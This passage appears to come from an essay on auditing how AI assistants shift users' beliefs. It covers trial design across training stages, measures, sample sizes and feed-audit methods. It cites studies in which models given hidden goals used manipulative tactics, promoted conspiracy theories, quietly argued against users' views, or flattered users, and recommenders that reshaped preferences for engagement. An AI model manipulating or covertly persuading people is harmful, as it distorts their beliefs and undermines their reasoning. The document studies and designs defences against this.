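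A trial of this length is practical. Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The first group used an unmodified chatbot, the second used one that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. An audit could keep this setup and replace the quietly persuasive chatbot with different stages of one model.

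Participants have to take the first survey before they are assigned to conditions. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, first measured beliefs after participants had finished a task under their assigned conditions. A later training session seemed to change some beliefs, but the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for the low starting point, so people had probably just recovered from an earlier dip.

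Having no assistant isn't a neutral condition either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to AI. In an audit, some of the difference in beliefs between people who use the product and people who use no assistant would therefore come from the second group hearing more of their colleagues' and friends' opinions.

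### Attributing the change to each stage

Here are invented results for one outcome, the distance that people moved toward the side they already favored, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Group | Average movement | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0 | – |
| No assistant | 1 | – |
| Base model | 2 | +1 (compared with no assistant) |
| Fine-tuned model | 5 | +3 |
| Preference-optimized model | 6 | +1 |
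| Product | 4 | −2 |

The changes add up to the product's total effect compared with no assistant:

1 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 3 points

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the increase. Something in the finished product, perhaps its hidden instructions, removes part of that increase. Compared with web search, the product's effect is 4 points.

Each stage's contribution depends on the order of training. Suppose the auditor also trains a version that skips supervised fine-tuning, and its users move 4 points. Preference optimization then adds 2 points to the base model but only 1 to the fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning adds 3 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. A company that always fine-tunes first can use the figures in the table to describe its own process, but not to predict what would happen if it dropped a stage.

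Testing every combination of training stages shows how much one stage's effect depends on the others. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds of persuasion training this way, using neither, each alone, and both, and found no significant sign that one changed the effect of the other. A similar test of ordinary tuning would be expensive, because detecting a 1-point difference between a stage's effects in two contexts takes groups twice as large as detecting a 1-point effect in one context.

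Differences in usefulness are harder to deal with. A base model that rambles will hardly change anyone's mind, because people stop reading. The 3 points that supervised fine-tuning adds may come from slanted training examples or from answers that are good enough to take seriously. Comparing only people who found their model equally useful wouldn't solve this, because how useful people find a model depends on which one they were assigned.

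A better baseline would be a second model fine-tuned on examples of the same quality but with different content, such as replies that never endorse the user's opinion. If its users' beliefs moved 2 points instead of 5, the content of the original examples would account for the difference. The web search group is a rougher check, since it shows how far people's beliefs move when they have a useful tool that doesn't converse with them.

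### What to measure

Users' average opinion can stay the same while every user's opinion changes. In this invented example, four people rate a policy at 20, 40, 60 and 80 before using one of four assistants.

| Assistant | Ratings afterwards | Average | Spread (SD) | Average movement toward own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Agrees with each user | 10, 35, 65, 90 | 50 | 30.2 | +7.5 |
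| Draws everyone to the middle | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 50 | 11.2 | −10 |
| Argues for the policy | 25, 45, 65, 85 | 55 | 22.4 | 0 |

The average reveals only the assistant that argues for the policy. Movement toward people's own side does not reveal that assistant, because the two supporters' gains cancel the two opponents' losses, but it does distinguish the other three. An audit therefore needs the average, the movement toward people's own side, and the spread.

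To calculate movement toward a person's own side, the auditor takes the change in the rating and reverses its sign for anyone who started below 50. People with extreme first answers tend to give milder second ones by chance, so this measure could be negative in every group. The groups can still be compared, because this tendency affects them all equally.

To measure movement toward the model's lean, the auditor has to find out which way the model leans. Asking users isn't reliable. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that some participants misperceived the AI's stance, although their agreement with it on opinion questions rose from 50% to 65.2%. The auditor should instead ask the model each question many times, without mentioning a user's opinion, and record its usual answer. Movement should then be measured in the same direction for all six groups, for example toward the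 product's lean. If it were measured toward each version's own lean, the measure would differ between groups, and there would be none for people without an assistant.

Certainty is separate from direction, since someone can become surer of a view without moving to another. On checkable questions, one score can combine certainty with accuracy. Participants state the probability that a claim is true, and the auditor calculates:

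error = (stated probability − truth)², where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one

An assistant might raise people's confidence from 60% to 90% in any claim they ask about. Their squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.01 on a true claim and rise from 0.36 to 0.81 on a false one. If half the claims were true, the average error would rise from 0.26 to 0.41. The number of right and wrong answers would not change, because everyone's confidence was already above 50%.

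Users' ratings can't replace a measure of accuracy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models instructed to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it, while models instructed to argue against it reduced belief. People rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and came away with more trust in AI.

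An audit that measures only beliefs may also miss some effects. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave about 4,000 Americans information about past inflation, a short conversation with an AI assistant, both, or neither. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending, but their uncertainty and their understanding of economics stayed much the same. Asking only what people expected inflation to be could have missed this, so an audit should also measure some decisions.

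The auditor also has to choose which topics to ask about. Most people won't discuss any given policy with an assistant in eight weeks, and including people who never raise it makes the average effect smaller. In the first survey, participants can list the subjects they expect to ask the assistant about, and the auditor can draw some of the questions from that list. Drawing them from the topics participants actually discussed would be a mistake, because the assigned version may influence which topics come up.

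### When a changed belief is a harm

When someone asks an assistant about a medicine and learns that it is dangerous with alcohol, the assistant has influenced their beliefs, as they wanted. An audit that counted all influence as harm would give its best score to an assistant that taught people nothing.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by its method. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation is wrong even if it fails, and it does a second kind of harm if it succeeds and leaves people worse off.

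The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how often it changed people's beliefs. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and in one version also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, those tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies with the extra instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's output is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they believe.

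Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has used a definition based on outcomes that counts a user as disempowered if conversations with Claude make their beliefs less accurate, shift their value judgments away from those they actually hold, or lead them to act against their values. Accuracy is fairly easy to test, but the part about values is much harder because people sometimes change their values for good reasons, and a survey can't easily distinguish a value someone "actually" holds from one they held last month.

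*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of such effects and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Conversations alone don't show what the users believed a month later, or what they would have believed without Claude. The randomized groups could provide that comparison.

On checkable questions, the auditor can reasonably count a change in belief as learning if the average error falls. For opinions, one option is to examine the claims people read before they changed their minds. If those claims were mostly accurate and included the main objections, there is little cause for concern. It is more worrying if the assistant left out the objections and people return to their earlier views when they read them. This test is imperfect, because some people keep a view they formed for bad reasons, and others give up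 a sound one after reading a clever objection.

### How many people

The size of each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two equal groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is d.

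A first survey reduces the number of people the auditor needs, because people's first answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. If the correlation between the two surveys is r, the auditor needs 1 − r² times as many people as without the first survey. A correlation of 0.7 gives 0.51, which is about half the sample.

| Effect to detect | Per group, no first survey | Per group, first survey (r = 0.7) | All six groups, first survey |
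|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 4,800 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,900 | 53,000 |

The smaller effect is probably the more realistic target. In Kalla's trial, eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Aldahoul and colleagues compared people who had no conversation with people who talked to a model that had no instructions to persuade. They found no significant movement toward the model's political position, and their interval excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance was of interest.

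These results suggest that an ordinary assistant's lean has little effect on political opinions over a few weeks, and each stage of tuning would account for only part of that effect. They are less informative about sycophancy, because Kalla's chatbot argued against what people already thought, and it may be easier to strengthen a view by agreeing with it than to change it.

Detecting small effects requires large samples, as Kalla's study illustrates. If its three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Even if answers to a first survey correlated at 0.7 with answers to the final one, a comparison of two such groups would have 80% power only for effects of about 0.09 SD or more. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD with the same power would require about 6,900 people per group.

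Real trials need even larger groups. If some people switch to another assistant, so that the share using the assigned tool differs between two groups by only 75 percentage points, an effect of 0.03 SD shrinks to 0.0225. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 / 0.75², or 1.78. If a fifth of the participants also skip the final survey, the number needed per group rises from 8,900 to about 19,800. Testing five comparisons at a stricter 1% level, to limit false positives, increases that number by roughly half.

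If answers follow a bell curve, detecting a 5% increase in the spread of opinions, measured by the SD, takes about 3,300 people per group. An academic team could recruit that many, and could look for effects of 0.1 SD, but an audit for effects of 0.03 SD is realistic mainly for a company that can recruit within its own product.

### New users, old users and moving targets

Most people willing to join an audit will have used an assistant before. Assigning them to the base model removes the tuning, but the experiment on X suggests that removing an optimizer may not undo its earlier effects.

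The auditor can recruit both new and existing users and randomize each group separately, which requires a full-sized sample of each. But people who still don't use an assistant may be unusually wary of AI and therefore hard to influence, so a difference between the two groups' results could reflect wariness as well as past use. With more time, the auditor could also create the history of use, by giving new users the product for several months and then moving a random half of them to the earlier stage.

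The versions also have to stay the same throughout the audit. The two releases of GPT-4o in Hackenburg's study had the same name, but one was clearly more persuasive. If a company replaced one with the other halfway through an audit, the result would be an average of two products. Keeping a version the same means saving a copy of the model, its hidden instructions, its randomness setting and the rules for its search tool.

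Freezing the product makes the trial slightly less realistic, since real users get updates. The auditor could add a group that receives every update as it comes out, and keep a dated record of the changes. None of the versions should learn from participants' conversations during the trial, or one group's behavior could affect what another group sees.

### Why the fifth reply cannot be compared with the fifth reply

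Only the first reply allows a fair comparison between conversations from two groups. After that, what users write depends on what the model has already told them, so comparing the conversations turn by turn is not a reliable way to find where opinions diverge.

Suppose 100 people in each group ask whether a wealth tax would work. In the group using a flattering model, 60 are satisfied after two replies and leave, and the 40 who continue are mostly skeptics with follow-up questions. In the group using a blunt model, 80 continue, including many who are annoyed. By the fifth reply, the auditor would be comparing 40 people who are mostly skeptics with a more varied group of 80.

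Belief reports after each turn can still show how opinions change within a group. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from a persuasive model. Of the 84 people whose answers they sorted by pattern, about half barely changed their opinion. The rest changed it a lot early on, then partly returned to their original view. A survey at the end of the conversation would show only the net change. But asking after every message could make people more careful about what they believe, so an audit of ordinary use should ask rarely.

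To study individual replies, the auditor can randomly choose which version of the assistant answers a user's message, giving each version the same conversation so far. This measures the effect of one reply from the tuned model at that point, but not the effect of using the tuned model throughout, since most of the earlier replies may have come from another version. To measure the effect of using it throughout, the auditor has to compare everyone originally assigned to each group after the same number of weeks, however much they talked to the assistant.

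### Testing outputs without testing people

An audit with tens of thousands of participants is too slow to repeat for every update. Researchers have proposed faster tests for feeds, which compare only what the system shows. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, start with rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users". For example, a rule might say that medical articles about COVID-19 shouldn't depend on whether the reader leans left or right. The auditor submits pairs of invented users who differ only in political leaning and tests whether their feeds differ by more than chance would explain.

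In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) apply the test to a ranked feed and a baseline feed for the same user. The baseline could be a chronological feed or a random selection of posts from sources the user chose to follow. They prefer this comparison to a general standard of acceptable content, which would probably conflict with free speech protections in the United States. The auditor doesn't need to see the algorithm's code or any real user's data.

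With a single feature, such as the share of posts that support a policy, the test is simple. Let a be that share in the ranked feed, b the share in the baseline feed and m the number of posts in each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the platform fails if:

(a − b)² / [a × (1 − a)] > (2 / m) × 3.84

The auditor repeats the calculation with b in the denominator, and the platform fails if either result exceeds the limit. With 100 posts per feed, the limit is 0.077. If 62% of the ranked posts and 50% of the baseline posts support the policy, the two results are 0.061 and 0.058, so the platform passes. With 400 posts per feed, the limit falls to 0.019, and the platform fails with the same percentages.

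A pass can therefore mean that the feeds are similar or that the auditor looked at too few posts. An audit would avoid rewarding small samples if it set the largest acceptable difference in advance and required the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit.

Cen and colleagues connect this test to people's behavior through what they call decision robustness. A feed can influence a decision only through its content, so if the two feeds are statistically indistinguishable, nobody could tell from a user's later decisions which one the user had seen. The guarantee is approximate and requires long feeds, posts that are independent draws from a stable distribution, and a statistical model that captures everything relevant. The test also doesn't measure whether the baseline is good, so a ranked feed full of conspiracy theories can pass if the user follows conspiracy theorists.

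*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) proposes similar procedures for comparing ranked feeds with reference feeds and for comparing pairs of users. These procedures also don't require access to the algorithm's inner workings.

The version of the audit that compares pairs of users suits assistants well. An auditor can send the same question from an invented conservative and an invented liberal and check whether the replies take different sides. This tests the finished product for sycophancy and requires no base model. Comparing the assistant with its base model is less suitable, because a useful assistant ought to differ from a model that may answer a question with more questions. The auditor would have to restrict that comparison to features that tuning has no good reason to change, such as which party's arguments come first.

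These tests work well only for the first reply, because later replies depend on one another and on what the user writes, so they aren't independent draws. A failed test shows that two versions give people different information, but it does not show whether anyone's beliefs will change.

### Judging a shift by the preferences people would have had

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system can make users easier to please by changing what they want, and their satisfaction will then look like success. Output tests don't check for this. The researchers propose predicting such changes before a company releases a new recommender.

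Their method first trains a model on past records of what users saw and chose, to predict how preferences change. It then simulates the new recommender and compares the resulting preference changes with "natural" ones, which they define as those that would occur if users saw random selections. To measure the gap, they take the items that a user chose under the new recommender and calculate how much the user would have valued them with natural preferences. They repeat this with the user's initial preferences.

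The table shows their results for simulated users, with higher numbers meaning more value.

| Recommender | Valued by new preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for unnatural shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term optimization produced the most engaged users, but they had come to like things they would otherwise have disliked. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and prevented most of this change in preferences.

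Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which changing preferences would be rewarded, so the results show that the measure can detect manipulation but not how common manipulation is. The measure is also designed to err on the side of caution. If a recommendation led someone to take up chess, the penalty would discourage that change too, because random selections might never have produced it.

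A trial with real people could use the same idea. Participants with no assistant could rate the advice that the product gave to similar people, without knowing where it came from. If the product's users rate the advice highly and the other participants don't, the product may have changed its users' standards for judging advice. The users may equally have learned enough to appreciate good advice, so the auditor would still have to check whether the advice was accurate.

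Simulated users can't yet replace the participants. Moore and colleagues found that language models simulating people didn't change their minds as people do, and that the choice of simulator affected which persuasive models seemed best. A simulator based on an explicit network of beliefs came closer to human behavior, as judged by another language model.

### Access, consent and the untuned model

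Researchers can already run most of this audit on open model families that include the intermediate stages, but few people use those models as their everyday assistant. To audit the leading products, researchers need the companies' help. Each company could run the stages on its own computers while an outside group controlled the random assignment and the surveys, so researchers wouldn't necessarily need copies of the models.

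Existing programs offer less than this. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and their percentages, so errors in the sorting were hard to catch. The groups studied existing conversations, and the pilot didn't assign users to different versions of Claude.

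European law only partly supports such an audit. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It also lets approved researchers obtain data to study risks to society. A feed without profiling can still be optimized, for example by ranking posts by overall popularity, so it isn't automatically a suitable baseline. These duties apply to an assistant only if it counts as such a platform or search engine, and access to data doesn't let researchers decide who uses which model.

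The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues explain. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A shift of 0.03 SD in average opinion would be hard to fit under such a definition, even if it affected millions of people. None of these provisions gives outside researchers a right to a company's base model.

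Giving people a base model is also risky, because it usually hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests or respond carefully to someone in distress. A safety filter would help, but the auditor should put the same filter on every version, since filtering only the base model would add another difference between the groups. The auditor should also exclude people at particular risk and stop the trial if serious problems appear. If the base model still seems too risky for eight weeks of open use, the auditor can test it in short sessions on selected topics and start the long trial with the fine-tuned model.

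Researchers should tell participants that they may get an experimental version that makes more mistakes, and that the study is about how the assistant affects their opinions. Knowing this may make participants more guarded, and the effects smaller than in ordinary use. Using the same wording for all groups keeps the comparison fair but doesn't correct for this reduction.

At the end, the auditor should correct any false claims that participants were given. Costello and colleagues found that correcting the false claims afterwards could reverse the increase in conspiracy belief. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. An audit that logs conversations could also correct the specific errors each person read.

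### What developers have tested

Akbulut's study may be the closest a developer has come to this design. It covered 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants stated a belief about a policy, an investment or a food supplement, talked to Gemini or read a set of cards, and stated the belief again. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Google used the method for the safety results it published with Gemini 3.

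Gemini usually changed beliefs more often than the cards did. Health was an exception, as people were less likely to become surer of an initial preference after talking to the version without manipulative instructions than after reading the cards. Results also differed significantly in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, so auditors who test only American users may learn little about users elsewhere.

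Google's study measured how much Gemini could influence people when given a hidden goal, compared with reading one-sided cards. It didn't test an earlier stage of the model or ordinary conversations without a goal, but it already has the surveys, decisions and debriefing that an audit needs. Removing the hidden goals and giving one group the model as it was before preference optimization would make it a small audit of how tuning changes the model's influence. MIT Media Lab describes a randomized trial of ChatGPT use over time that OpenAI took part in, but that trial focused on social and emotional outcomes.
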